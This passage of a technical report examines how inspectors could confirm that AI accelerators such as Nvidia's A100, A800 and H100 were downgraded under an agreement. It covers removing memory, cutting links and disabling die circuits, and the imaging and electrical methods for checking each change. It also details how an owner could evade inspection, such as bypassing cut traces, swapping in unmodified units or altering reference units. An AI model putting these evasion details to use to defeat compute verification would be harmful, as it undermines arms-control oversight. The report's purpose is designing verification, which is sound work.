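The software raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or about one in every 3,000, which the researchers reasonably call a very good rate. The university doesn't split the total by generation, but it averages 125 for each of the four chips. This matters because an inspector has to decide about a whole chip. If any alarm counted as a failure, an untouched chip would almost certainly fail. Only 37 of the 537 flagged cells (7%) were real changes, and an analyst would need to look at all 537 to find them.

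Checking 537 images by eye is tedious but feasible. At the same error rate, inspecting a whole accelerator die would produce too many false alarms to check this way. If half of an H100's 80 billion transistors were in logic cells of ten transistors each, the die would have four billion of these cells, and inspecting them would produce about 1.3 million false alarms. If the inspectors knew the change was confined to a block of 1 mm², they could expect fewer than 2,000. This is a strong reason for an agreement to specify where on the die the owner must make the change.

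### What a reference unit adds

An inspector can usually reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before flagging a unit, but will then miss more violations. Comparing the unit with a good reference unit can reduce both errors, because it shows which odd-looking features are normal.

Suppose that reconnecting a broken joint leaves it 3 micrometres thicker than an untouched one on average. Among untouched joints, thickness varies with a standard deviation of 2 micrometres across all production batches but only 1 micrometre within a batch. The inspector measures one joint per unit and flags it if it is more than 1.5 micrometres thicker than expected. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, the results depend on the comparison:

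| Expected thickness comes from | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The average for all batches | 77% | 23% |
| Several reference units from the same batch | 93% | 7% |

Several reference units would be more useful than one, because with only one the inspector couldn't tell whether a difference was suspicious or ordinary variation. A reference from the wrong batch could make this even harder. For instance, an accelerator maker may buy HBM from more than one supplier, so two legitimate stacks could differ inside.

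Laboratories that test for counterfeits often have no reference to compare parts with. PJLA's checklist lets them use an authentic sample or the limits on the maker's data sheet. If neither is available, they look for consistency within the lot. Much of the evidence in the GAO case was inconsistency among parts that supposedly came from one lot, such as dies with different revision numbers. One manufacturer told the laboratory that such a mix was "very unusual", so a genuine lot could still contain one.

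Checking whether downgraded accelerators match one another is a poor test for alterations, because an owner who reversed the downgrade in the same way on every unit would have a consistent stock. Comparison with a reference unit has the same problem if the owner supplied that unit and altered it too. Inspectors need reference units whose history they trust, including examples of both the original product and the finished downgrade.

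### What carries over to accelerators

Sensitivity measured on ordinary counterfeits probably overstates how well these methods would detect accelerators that a state had restored. Counterfeiters work for profit and have little reason to do better than their customers' checks require. The parts GAO bought from among the cheapest offers had scratches, mismatched colours and the wrong metal in their leads. A state could afford a clean room, the original materials and plenty of spare units to practise on. It could also buy the same scanner the inspectors use, test each restored unit and present only those that passed.

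The outward signs that exposed the GAO parts would also be less informative, because the agreed downgrade may itself leave scratches and new solder.

If an agreement specifies where a declared downgrade was made, the inspector knows where to look. Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues (2022), in *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits using a Scanning Electron Microscope*, point out that people searching for tampering often don't know where the altered feature is before they start imaging. This is a serious handicap because most laboratory instruments for nanometre-scale X-ray tomography require the operator to choose a region micrometres across and destroy the rest of the sample. Knowing the location lets the inspector tune the highest-resolution instrument to that one change, though it doesn't help find a repair made elsewhere.

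The chips in these studies were also much simpler than an accelerator. GAO bought parts such as amplifiers and voltage regulators, and one die carried a copyright date of 1986. The newest chip in the red-team study was several generations behind the H100. According to *German Researchers Devise New Method to Detect Manipulations in Chips* (Tupe, 2023), the team inspected portions of two square millimetres. The H100's processor die is about 400 times as large. Nakamura and colleagues built a more recent instrument, but they demonstrated it on a 130 nm chip, where it resolved 160 nm features.

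This gap matters less for large changes. A CT scan should almost always reveal a missing HBM stack, whatever the generation of the processor beside it. There is much less evidence on detecting a single cut wire or blown fuse on a leading-edge die, and the red-team results suggest that sensitivity would be lower there than on the older chips.

A blind trial would be a better guide than any of these comparisons. Inspectors would examine a mix of properly downgraded accelerators and ones that a skilled workshop had secretly repaired, without knowing which were which. If they caught all 29 repaired units in the trial, they could be 95% confident that their sensitivity was above 90%. If they cleared all 59 compliant units, they could be equally confident that their false-alarm rate was below 5%. At $30,000 each, the 88 accelerators would cost less than $3 million, but the result would apply only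 to that product, that downgrade and a workshop of similar skill.

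## How can an inspector confirm that memory was removed or links were cut?

An inspector's chance of confirming a change to memory or links depends on how the owner made it. To take away 8 gigabytes (GB) of an accelerator's memory, an owner could remove a memory stack, break its connections or turn it off with a setting, which would leave nothing for an inspector to see.

### Three ways to take away a memory stack

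A missing memory stack is the easiest change to confirm. If its position is empty, an inspector can see the gap as soon as the heat sink comes off. A manufacturer or workshop may instead fill the position with a blank, a plain piece of silicon that keeps the top of the package level.

An inspector can usually tell a blank from real memory in an X-ray image. Solder joints connect the dies in a real stack, and many of them line up vertically. Nine aligned joints, each with 10 µm of solder, would remove about a third of a 60 keV beam, while a solid silicon blank as tall as the stack would remove about 5%. In a CT scan, the blank would appear as a block with no metal inside, and a cross-section would show one piece of silicon instead of a stack of thin dies.

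If the owner leaves the stack in place and breaks its connections, the evidence is much smaller. NVIDIA (2020) lists ten memory controllers for the five stacks on the A100, Nvidia's main AI accelerator before the H100. Each controller handles 512 bits at a time, so each stack has 1,024 data connections to the processor, plus others for power, timing signals and commands.

An ordinary X-ray image of a disconnected stack would probably look normal. A CT scan could show missing or cracked microbumps, but it might not show cuts in the interposer wiring. Yahyaei and colleagues couldn't resolve this wiring in their scan of a P100. They suggest that designers leave at least 2.5 µm between the bumps and the wiring for a scanner with a resolution of 0.5 µm. An accelerator already in use may not meet that guideline. A cross-section would show a cut only if the polished face passed through it.

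The number of broken connections matters too. Cutting a few power or timing connections might disable a whole stack, but a workshop would need to repair only those few to restore it. HBM also has some spare connections that can replace faulty ones, so cutting a single data wire might not disable anything. An agreement would do better to require a large, obvious break. For example, a trench 50 µm wide through the interposer, between the processor and the stack, would sever every wire it crossed and show up in a fairly coarse CT scan. It might also crack the interposer, so engineers would need to test it on real packages first.

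Turning off a memory stack with a firmware setting doesn't change its physical structure, so an X-ray image, a CT scan and a cross-section would all show normal memory. If the owner blew a fuse instead, the only physical change would be a mark about a micrometre long on the processor die, which these methods would almost certainly miss.

| Change | X-ray image | CT scan | Cross-section |
|---|---|---|---|
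| Blank in place of the stack | Pattern of joints missing | Solid block without internal metal | One piece of silicon |
| Stack present, connections broken | Usually looks normal | Missing or cracked joints; cut interposer wires may not show | A gap, if the section passes through it |
| Stack disabled by a setting | Looks normal | Looks normal | Looks normal |

### Nvidia's sixth memory position

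An inspector can't replace the scan by counting the blocks around the processor. For example, in NVIDIA's description, the full A100 processor design has six memory stacks, but the A100 as sold has five. The H100 also has six stacks in the full design and five in both launch versions, according to NVIDIA (2022).

When the A100 came out, even specialist journalists couldn't establish what was in the sixth position. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers* describes six stacks around the processor, but when the outlet asked about the sixth, Nvidia would say only that it was shipping products with five. Smith (2020) reported in *NVIDIA Announces A100 80GB* that all six were memory and that Nvidia had disabled one to increase the number of usable units.

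Yole Group's *Advanced packaging solutions in HPC and consumer*, a teardown comparing the A100 with a competing AMD accelerator, differs from Smith's account. It identifies the block in the A100's sixth position as a filler die, another name for a blank. The teardown is better evidence because Yole Group's analysts opened the package and examined cross-sections, but it applies only to the units they opened. Nvidia could have put a failed memory stack in the same position in other batches.

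The sixth position doesn't always hold a blank in the H100's generation either. The contents list of Yole Group's teardown report *Nvidia H100 Tensor Core GPU* includes a filler die. But AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces H100 NVL* describes a later version that uses all six stacks and lets customers use 94 of the 96 GB. TechInsights' *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* reports six real stacks in the package of an H100-generation processor from Nvidia's Grace Hopper, which combines that processor with a general-purpose one.

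An owner could easily deceive an inspector who doesn't know that an unmodified A100 has five memory stacks and one blank. If the owner agreed to remove one stack from each A100, a modified unit should have four stacks and two blanks. An inspector who thought the A100 started with six stacks would find five stacks and one blank in an unmodified unit and wrongly conclude that the owner had complied.

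The inspector therefore needs a reference unit of exactly the same version, not just the same product family. Designs differ in how many memory stacks and spare positions they originally have. In Yole Group's comparison, AMD's MI210 has four stacks and no spare position, so a blank on that accelerator would be much stronger evidence of a change. Nvidia's newer GB100 has eight stacks, according to TechInsights.

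### What is inside the block?

Yole Group's *NVIDIA A100 Ampere GPU* describes each memory stack in the 40 GB A100 as eight 1 GB memory dies and one logic die, connected by microbumps and TSVs. These internal connections are the best evidence that a block is memory. Microbumps underneath the block are weaker evidence, because a blank might also have them to hold it in place.

The top of the block can also mislead an inspector. TrendForce explains that HBM has a dummy die on top, which keeps the stack at the required height, protects the memory and helps carry away heat. An infrared photograph from above might therefore show only plain silicon even if there were working memory dies underneath. An acoustic scan could also miss those dies if it recorded only the first few echoes.

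A CT slice halfway up the block is a better test. In real memory, the slice should show many copper vias or a layer of solder joints, depending on its exact height, while a blank should show neither. By the two-to-three rule, joints 20 µm across need a resolution of 7 to 10 µm, and vias 5 µm across need about 2 µm. The inspector could look for the joints first, then run the slower, finer scan for vias if the result was unclear.

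An owner would struggle to disguise working memory as a blank, because the memory can't work without its metal connections. But an owner could easily pass off a working stack as a dead one, since a stack that failed its factory tests can look just like a good one. An agreement should therefore require a blank or an empty position, and not accept a stack that the owner says is dead.

Even a correct count of stacks and dies doesn't establish the memory's capacity. Smith explains that the A100's 40 GB and 80 GB versions both use five stacks of eight memory dies, but each die in the larger version holds 2 GB instead of 1 GB. If an owner removed two stacks from an 80 GB unit and declared it a downgraded 40 GB unit, an inspector who found three stacks might assume they held 24 GB. They would hold 48 GB, more than an unmodified 40 GB unit.

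The inspector could compare the size of the dies or the arrangement of their vias with reference units of both versions. A teardown could settle the question by identifying the memory dies. TechInsights, for example, identified the memory in Grace Hopper as a specific SK Hynix part with 16 gigabits (2 GB) per die.

Putting a memory stack back into a finished package would be much harder than changing a setting. A workshop would have to remove the blank, clean thousands of tiny pads, align and solder a new stack, and fill the gap with resin. The processor's memory controllers for that position would also have to work. The job probably requires equipment like a packaging factory's, and the new resin and joints might show up in a later scan. An owner who had kept some unmodified accelerators could more easily swap one in, which inspectors would have to detect by tracking units rather than imaging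 them.

### Following a link from the die to the server

Removing memory has less effect if the accelerators can still share what remains. According to NVIDIA's data sheet for the A800, a version of the A100 with slower links, two 40 GB cards can connect to provide up to 80 GB. An agreement that limits memory may therefore need to limit links as well.

Each NVLink connection in an A100 carries 200 gigabits (25 GB) per second in each direction. According to NVIDIA, each pair of signal wires carries 50 gigabits per second, so a link needs four pairs in each direction. The A100's 12 links therefore use 96 pairs, or 192 wires. To cut every link, the owner has to interrupt all 96 pairs.

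The link wires run from the processor die down through the package to the circuit board. Their route from there depends on the form of the accelerator. According to Lenovo Press, A800s in the SXM format, a module that mounts flat on a server board, connect through that board, while A800s on ordinary expansion cards use a separate bridge that joins up to two cards.

The table follows this path from the outside inwards. The sizes are typical, and the required resolution is one-half to one-third of each feature's size. The last column gives estimates of how hard the repair would be for a skilled workshop.

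| Location of the cut | Feature size | Resolution needed | Difficulty of reconnecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge or connector | Millimetres to centimetres | Naked eye | Easy: fit a new part |
| Copper trace on the board | About 0.1 mm wide | 30–50 µm | Fairly easy: solder fine wire across the gap |
| Solder ball under the package | 0.5 mm | About 0.2 mm | Moderate: lift the package and replace the solder |
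| Trace in the substrate | 10–20 µm wide | 3–10 µm | Hard: dig down to the trace and bridge it |
| C4 bump under the interposer | About 100 µm | 30–50 µm | Very hard: separate the interposer from the substrate |
| Interposer wire | 0.5–2 µm wide | 0.2–1 µm | Very hard: open the package and rebuild the wire |
| Microbump under the die | 20–40 µm | 7–20 µm | Very hard: remove and remount the die |
| Circuit on the die | Nanometres to micrometres | Electron microscope for the smallest changes | Depends on how the owner disabled it |

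These resolutions are enough to find a missing piece, but a hairline crack in a solder joint is much thinner than the joint and needs a sharper scan. The agreed method should therefore remove material rather than crack it. A gap several millimetres long in a board trace is easy to see. Bridging it with a hand-soldered wire would probably distort signals at 50 gigabits per second, though the repaired link might still work at a lower speed.

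The cuts that are easiest to see are generally also the easiest to reverse. The owner could also get around a cut on the board by removing the whole package and soldering it to an undamaged board, as electronics workshops already do with large packages. An inspector who finds a cut on the board has therefore confirmed only that the board was changed, and the processor may still be able to use its links on another board.

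A reasonable compromise might be to grind away the link's solder pads on the underside of the package, along with some of the copper behind them. The pads are large enough to check with a coarse CT scan or laminography, and the damage would stay with the package if the owner moved it to another board. A skilled workshop could perhaps rebuild a few pads, but rebuilding 192 well enough for high-speed signals would be much harder.

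Cutting every NVLink connection would not isolate the accelerator. It would still have its PCIe connection, the standard link to the host computer, which it needs to receive work. The host can pass data from the accelerator to others over a network. NVIDIA gives the A100's PCIe speed as 31.5 GB per second, about a tenth of the combined speed of its NVLink connections in one direction. For the H100, it gives 64 GB per second for PCIe and 450 GB per second for NVLink, so PCIe is about a seventh as fast.

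The owner could also cut some of the PCIe wiring. The full connection has 16 lanes, each with one pair of wires in each direction. An A100 with only one working lane would have about 2 GB per second of PCIe bandwidth. An inspector could check the missing lanes the same way as missing NVLink wires.

### Locating a break with an electrical echo

X-ray images show the shape of a gap. An engineer can find where an electrical path ends with time-domain reflectometry, which involves sending a sharp rise in voltage into the wire and timing the echo. The accelerator can stay switched off during this test, so its firmware can't affect the result.

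An echo occurs wherever the wire's impedance changes. Impedance here is the ratio of voltage to current in the travelling signal. If the signal passes from a section with impedance Z₀ to one with impedance Z, the reflected fraction is:

ρ = (Z − Z₀)/(Z + Z₀)

This formula has the same form as the one for ultrasound echoes. If the impedance doesn't change, ρ is zero and there is no echo. At a complete break, Z is practically infinite, so ρ is 1 and the whole signal comes back. At a short circuit to ground, Z is zero, so ρ is −1 and the whole signal comes back inverted.

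The delay gives the distance to the break:

distance = signal speed × delay / 2

In common circuit-board material, an electrical signal travels at about half the speed of light, or 150 mm per nanosecond. Suppose the engineer connects the instrument at the edge of the board and receives a strong echo after 0.40 nanoseconds. The break is then 150 × 0.40 / 2 = 30 mm away. If the maker's drawing shows the wire reaches the package after 50 mm, the break is on the board, 20 mm short of the package. In an uncut wire, an echo from the package would take about 0.67 nanoseconds.

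A 2% error in the assumed speed would shift the estimated position of the break by only 0.6 mm. How quickly the voltage rises usually matters more. If the rise takes 30 picoseconds (thousandths of a nanosecond), echoes from features less than about 2 mm apart blend together. The engineer could tell a cut on the board from one well inside the package, but couldn't tell a broken microbump from a broken C4 bump a fraction of a millimetre away. A 5-picosecond rise would reduce the limit to about 0.4 mm, which is still too coarse to tell the two bumps apart.

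Even an intact link can return a strong echo from the die when the processor is off, because the processor's input circuit may not match the wire's impedance. The inspector would need to compare the echo's delay with that of an intact reference unit. This should reveal a cut on the board or in the substrate, but a broken microbump might look almost the same as an intact connection.

The method also tests only the path that the engineer connects to. An owner could leave a cut trace in place and run a new wire around it from the package to a hidden connector. The test would correctly show that the original trace was broken but miss the new wire, so the inspector would still need photographs and X-ray images to look for added wiring. If the owner had removed the original connector, the engineer would need another suitable place to attach a probe.

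Reflectometry is less useful for memory. The data wires between the processor and an HBM stack are only a few millimetres long and stay inside the package, so the engineer can't reach them from the board. CT and cross-sections remain the main options for finding broken memory connections.

### The A800's missing bandwidth

Nvidia's A800 is a useful commercial comparison because its links were deliberately slowed. In 2022, US export rules restricted sales to China of AI chips that connected to other chips at 600 GB per second or more. The A100 reached that limit, so Nvidia introduced the A800, which had 400 GB per second links and, according to a company statement to Reuters in The Express Tribune, "cannot be programmed to exceed it".

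AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* describes the A800 as essentially an A100 with limited connections and reports Nvidia's claim that the hardware enforces the limit. Neither Nvidia's statement nor the article explains how. The company might have removed wires from the board or package, or blown fuses on the processor die.

The A800's speed of 400 GB per second suggests that four of the A100's 12 links are inactive. Each link carries 50 GB per second, counting both directions, so eight links would provide 400. BestHub's *Detailed Overview of GPU Server Architectures* supports this with a software readout from a server with eight A800s, which lists eight links between each pair of accelerators. BestHub is not an authoritative source, but its figure matches Nvidia's published speeds.

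This kind of readout still doesn't show where the other links stop. A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *H100 NVL status show 18/17 links?*, gives a similar readout for an H100 NVL. It lists 18 links for one accelerator, 12 with a speed beside them and six blank. A blank could mean that nothing is attached to the link, that firmware has turned it off or that someone has cut it.

If Nvidia disabled the A800's links with fuses on the die, the rest of the path could be identical to an A100's. In that case, an X-ray image would show the same solder balls and traces, and an electrical echo would return from the die after the same delay, so an inspector would find no cut even if Nvidia's claim were true.

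For export control, the US government could set a speed and rely partly on a US company to enforce it. A state that distrusts the manufacturer would want evidence it could check for itself. If an agreement specified only a speed of 400 GB per second, the owner could comply without leaving a visible cut. The agreement would have to specify which links the owner must break, and where, for inspectors to confirm the change with these instruments.

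A laboratory could compare the A800 with the A100 fairly cheaply. CRN's *Nvidia Revs North American Channel To Sell Workstation Version Of Banned-In-China A800* reports that Nvidia later offered a workstation version in North America, after tighter export rules stopped sales to China. X-ray images and reflectometry of both products would show whether the limit involved missing wires. If the two products looked the same, the laboratory would have to examine the die.

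The table below gives the most suitable method for each change. Entries marked "inference" are based on physics or on results from other hardware, and those marked "partly inference" also draw on examinations of accelerators.

| Change | Best method | Evidence obtained | Remaining doubt | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank in place of a memory stack | CT slice halfway up the block, compared with the same version | No memory in that position | The position may have been blank originally; other stacks may hold more than declared | Partly inference: teardowns found blanks in the A100 and H100 |
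| Memory stack present, connections broken | Sharp CT at the agreed location, then cross-sections of a few units | Missing joints or a visible gap | Fine wires may not show; spare connections may still work | Inference |
| Memory stack disabled by a setting | None of the imaging methods | The stack is present | A new setting may restore it | Inference |
| Connector or board trace removed | Photographs, X-ray images and reflectometry | A break and its location | The owner may add a bypass or move the package to a new board | Inference |
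| Solder pads or substrate traces removed | CT or laminography, with reflectometry | A gap that stays with the package | A skilled workshop may rebuild the path | Inference |
| Microbumps or interposer wires broken | Sharp CT, then cross-sections | A gap close to the die | Cut interposer wires may not show | Partly inference: CT of a P100 showed microbumps but not fine wiring |
| Link disabled on the die | Examination of the die | Depends on the method of disabling | The external wiring may look completely normal | Inference: Nvidia has not explained the A800's limit |

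## How can an inspector tell that circuits on the die were disabled?

Disabling circuits is the hardest kind of downgrade to confirm because the circuits usually stay on the die, whereas a missing memory stack leaves a gap in the package. If an owner switches off half of an accelerator's arithmetic units, all their transistors may still be present and in working order, with only a few blown fuses or a firmware setting keeping them off.

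### What each way of disabling a circuit leaves behind

IEEE's *eFuse* describes a typical electrical fuse whose conductor is a thin strip of polysilicon (a form of silicon) coated with cobalt silicide. A strong current pushes cobalt atoms towards one end of the strip, a process called electromigration, and leaves the other end almost bare. This raises the resistance from around a hundred ohms to more than a million, but the strip is still there and its outline may hardly change, so an inspector would have to detect the missing cobalt.

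Newer chips generally have metal fuses. Chipmakers used to make fuses in the same polysilicon layer as the transistors' gates, but could no longer do so after switching to metal gates. Design & Reuse's *A Look at Metal eFuses* describes the replacements that Intel and TSMC adopted. The H100 is from a later generation, so its fuses are probably metal too. A blown metal fuse should contain a tiny gap, which would be easier to recognise than missing cobalt if the image were sharp enough.

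A fuse usually stores one bit and doesn't carry the power for a whole block. When the chip starts up, it copies the fuse values into registers, which determine which blocks switch on. An inspector therefore can't tell much from an image of a blown fuse without the maker's map of what each fuse controls. The inspector also needs to know whether firmware can overwrite the copied value, because if it can, it could switch a disabled block back on.

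Older chips often had laser fuses, metal links that a technician cut with a laser before packaging. *Product specific sub-micron e-fuse reliability and design qualification* explains that designers have to leave space around a laser fuse in case the beam is misaligned, and usually a cavity to catch debris. That makes laser fuses larger and easier to find. Electrical fuses have mostly replaced them, partly because a maker can blow an electrical fuse after the chip is packaged.

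An owner could also damage the circuits directly. The sizes below are estimates.

| Way of disabling a circuit | Physical trace | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware setting | None on the die | None |
| Electrical fuse | Missing cobalt or a gap in metal | About 1 µm or less |
| Laser fuse | Cut link with empty space around it | Several µm |
| Wire cut with an ion beam | Narrow trench, plus a pit dug to reach the wire | 1 µm for the cut, tens of µm for the pit |
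| Area melted with a laser | Damaged silicon and wiring | Tens of µm or more |
| Hole milled through the die | Missing silicon, circuits and solder joints | 0.1 mm or more |

### The disabled circuits in an ordinary H100

Ordinary accelerators already contain disabled circuits. According to NVIDIA, the full processor design behind the H100, called GH100, has 144 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that do most of the arithmetic. The H100 module that mounts flat on a server board has 132 of them enabled and the expansion card version has 114, but the rest are still on the die.

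Makers do this because large dies often have manufacturing defects. Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance*, use a standard formula for the fraction of dies that have none:

Y = (α/(α + λ))^α

Here λ is the average number of defects per die, and α describes how evenly the defects are spread among dies. At the example rate of 0.15 defects per square centimetre, the 814 mm² GH100 die would have 1.2 defects on average. With α = 2, only 39% of dies would be perfect. A maker that sold only perfect dies would throw away most of its output. Makers therefore disable the faulty blocks, a practice engineers call floorsweeping, and also disable some working blocks so that every unit has the advertised number of active ones.

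Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling*, list the counts for several generations of Nvidia accelerators:

| Accelerator | Blocks in the full design | Blocks enabled | Share disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 84 | 80 | 5% |
| A100 | 128 | 108 | 16% |
| H100 (expansion card) | 144 | 114 | 21% |
| H200 | 144 | 132 | 8% |
| B200 (two dies) | 160 | 148 | 8% |

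The disabled blocks also differ between units of the same product. On a GH100 die, the blocks come in pairs, and nine pairs make a cluster of 18. Fan and colleagues mapped 28 H200s, which use the same die as the H100, and found four distributions of working blocks among the eight clusters. In 23 units, every cluster had either 16 or 18 working blocks. One of the other five had a cluster with only 10. Even units with the same distribution may have different pairs disabled within a cluster. If any six of the 72 pairs could be disabled, about 156 million patterns would be possible.

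Two compliant accelerators could have different fuses blown, so an inspector couldn't treat a difference from a reference unit as suspicious. A better reference would be a record of the same unit from just after its downgrade, or the maker's record of which blocks it disabled on each die.

Floorsweeping also leaves spare capacity on the die. If Nvidia's defect rate is close to the example above, most of the 12 disabled blocks in a typical H100 probably work. An owner who found a way to switch them back on could use up to 9% more processing blocks than the product's specification allows. An agreement that limits the number of working blocks should therefore cover the ones the factory disabled.

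### Counting live blocks with software

Fan and colleagues found the working blocks without opening the hardware. Their software launches small groups of tasks that the hardware must keep within one cluster, and records which block runs each task. On the H200, this located 124 of the 132 working blocks. To place the other eight, the software ran them alongside each cluster in turn and measured how fast they could all read data. Blocks in the same cluster share a connection, so they slow one another down. The test takes less than a minute per accelerator, and its results matched those of a separate diagnostic tool on every card the team tested.

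Like other performance tests, this one can prove a violation but not compliance, because working blocks can sit idle. When Kuruppu and colleagues ran tasks singly or in pairs on an H100, they saw all 132 blocks in use. When they ran tasks in groups of four or eight, no more than 120 blocks worked at once, although the hardware had not changed. Fan and colleagues also describe a mode that divides an H200 into isolated parts. One common division leaves eight working blocks unused.

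### X-ray ptychography

Ptychography can image a chip's wiring in three dimensions at a resolution of a few tens of nanometres or better. It requires a synchrotron, a ring the size of a large building in which fast-moving electrons give off very bright X-rays. The X-rays are coherent, meaning that their waves are in step, so when the wiring in a small spot on the chip scatters them, the scattered waves interfere and form a pattern on a distant detector. The operator then moves the beam to a spot that overlaps the previous one. Because neighbouring patterns contain information about some of the same wiring, software can search for the one structure that fits them all. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image with detail much finer than the beam's width.

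Levi and Aeppli's team first tried this on a $50 Intel processor from the 22 nm generation (*The Naked Chip*, 2022). They removed the packaging, cut out a cylinder 10 µm wide and scanned it with a 2 µm beam, aiming for a resolution of 13 nm. The images clearly showed the copper wiring, including flaws in the connections between layers.

Cutting out cylinders doesn't work for searching a whole die, so the team built a second instrument that uses laminography, the tilted arrangement suited to flat objects. It reached a resolution of 18.9 nm on chips from the 16 nm generation, according to *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023). In one test, the team put a small flaw into the design file and compared the file with the scan. Levi and Aeppli report that the mismatch was immediately obvious. Synchrotron resolution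 has since improved to 4 nm, according to a 2024 result cited in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*. That should be fine enough to show a blown metal fuse, though none of these experiments looked for one.

Preparing an accelerator for this method would destroy it, although Levi and Aeppli describe the method as non-destructive. Their X-rays penetrate only about 30 µm of silicon. An accelerator's processor die is about 700 µm thick, and fewer than one X-ray in ten billion would get through it. A laboratory would therefore have to take the die out of its package and grind away nearly all the silicon behind the circuits.

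### Tabletop X-ray tomography

Synchrotrons are scarce and inconvenient for inspecting chips, so researchers at NIST and Sandia National Laboratories built an X-ray scanner that fits in an ordinary laboratory. It uses an electron microscope to fire electrons at a layer of platinum 100 nm thick, which the researchers deposit directly on the back of the chip. The platinum emits X-rays from a spot about 100 nm wide, and these pass through the wiring and spread out on their way to a detector. Because the source is only about 10 µm from the wiring, the image on the detector is thousands of times larger than the wiring itself.

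Some electrons pass through the platinum and produce unwanted X-rays from a wider area. To filter these out, Nakamura and colleagues used a detector that measures the energy of each X-ray, and kept mainly the X-rays with energies characteristic of platinum. The detector had only 240 pixels and had to be cooled to less than one degree above absolute zero. Collecting the data for six layers of a 130 nm chip took more than 200 hours.

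In 2026, the NIST group replaced it with a commercial detector that has over four million pixels. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* reports that the new version scanned the same part of the chip in just over 10 hours, at a resolution of 75 to 80 nm. The scan covered about 1,200 cubic micrometres, and the group calculated that less than two hours of data would have given a similar image. The chip's smallest wires were 160 nm wide, but the finest wiring in an H100 is several times narrower than the scanner can resolve.

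The preparation is as drastic as for ptychography. The researchers ground the chip down to about 12 µm, including the silicon they left as a spacer. In a paper on an earlier version, *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography*, Szypryt, Bennett and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that the chip stops working during preparation. They still call the method non-destructive because a laboratory can repeat the measurement. This is an advantage over delayering, because a second laboratory could examine the same piece of silicon if the parties disagreed about a scan, although the owner would not get a working accelerator back.

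### Infrared photographs through the back of the die

Infrared photographs help guide a teardown, but they can also be taken without one, leaving the accelerator intact. For *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, the researcher Andrew Huang photographed chips using small infrared lamps and exposures of several seconds. They included a touchscreen controller 3.9 mm wide, still attached to its circuit board, and a processor from the 55 nm generation, 8 mm wide. At the highest magnification, each pixel covered 1.13 µm, close to the limit for this kind of light.

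The photographs showed memory blocks, the circuits that drive external connections, and some of the larger transistors. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* estimates that infrared images can establish the size of a memory block to within a few rows or columns, even on chips from generations below 10 nm.

The camera needs a clear view of the silicon, so the heat sink and any lid have to come off. A rough or painted surface would blur the picture. An H100's die is nearly 3 cm across and thicker than the silicon in a phone chip, so the photographer would probably need brighter light or longer exposures. All of this is easier than preparing a die for a synchrotron.

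Infrared photographs should reveal a damaged area tens of micrometres wide. They might also show where the fuses are, but they would not show whether a fuse was blown. They are less useful for finding a cut in the upper wiring, because the lowest metal layer would obstruct the view.

| Method | Resolution | Chip tested | Area or volume, and time | Preparation | Accelerator still works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
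| Ptychographic tomography | Target of 13 nm | 22 nm Intel processor | Cylinder 10 µm wide; time not stated | Cut out the cylinder | No |
| Ptychographic laminography | 19 nm | 16 nm chip | 40 µm wide in 60 hours | Remove and thin the die | No |
| Tabletop tomography, 2022 | 160 nm features visible | 130 nm chip | About 1,200 µm³ in more than 200 hours | Thin the die and coat it with platinum | No |
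| Laboratory nanotomography, 2026 | 75–80 nm | Same 130 nm chip | About 1,200 µm³ in 10 hours | Thin the die and coat it with platinum | No |
| Infrared photography | About 1 µm | 55 nm processor | Die 8 mm wide; seconds per photograph | Expose and clean the back of the die | Yes |

### From a small sample to a whole die

Levi and Aeppli's team took 60 hours to scan an area 40 µm wide at a resolution of 19 nm. If the area was square, it covered 0.0016 mm². At that rate, the time for a whole GH100 die would be:

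814 mm² / 0.0016 mm² ≈ 509,000 scans

509,000 scans × 60 hours ≈ 30.5 million hours, or about 3,500 years

A coarser scan at 500 nm covered a square 0.3 mm on a side in 30 hours. Scanning the whole die that way would still take about 31 years, and the image would be too coarse to show a blown fuse.

Searching a known region is far more practical. *A compact eFUSE programmable array memory for SOI CMOS* (2007) describes a fuse on a 65 nm chip that occupies 6.2 µm², including its control transistor. About 250 of these fuses would fit in one scan of a 40 µm square, so an inspector who knew their location could image them all in two and a half days. A bank of 4,096 fuses would take 16 scans, or 40 days. The 2026 laboratory scanner could cover the same square in about 44 hours at its published rate, and perhaps nine hours with the shorter exposure, but it might not resolve the gap in a fuse.

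These times should fall. In 2022, Levi and Aeppli expected better X-ray sources and optics to eventually provide 10,000 times as many X-rays. If scanning sped up as much, the 3,500 years would shrink to about four months. In the 2023 laminography paper, a neural network also cut the time needed to reconstruct a chip by a factor of up to 9.57, though inspectors should treat the network's output with the same caution as artificially sharpened HBM scans.

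By comparison, a 24-megapixel camera could photograph the whole die in infrared within minutes. At 1.13 µm per pixel, this would take about 27 photographs, plus some extra to allow for overlap. The parties can avoid most of the difficulty if they can choose a change that is visible at micrometre resolution.

### Die changes that would be easier to inspect

For accelerators already in use, the most promising option is probably to destroy part of each unwanted block. If the processing blocks take up half of an H100's die, each pair of blocks is about 2.4 mm on a side. A mark 100 µm wide would be almost 90 pixels across in an infrared photograph. The mark would have to destroy something the pair can't work without, such as its power supply or its connection to the rest of the chip. The maker would need to identify a suitable place.

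However, an owner could scorch the back of the silicon without reaching the circuits, and the burn would hide the intact circuits from the camera. A hole about 0.5 mm wide, milled through the die, would be more convincing. It would remove the silicon, the circuits and the microbumps underneath, so an ordinary CT scan could confirm its depth. A workshop can't rebuild missing transistors on a finished die. But the milling might crack the die or cause a short circuit, so engineers would have to test it on spare accelerators before anyone wrote it into an agreement.

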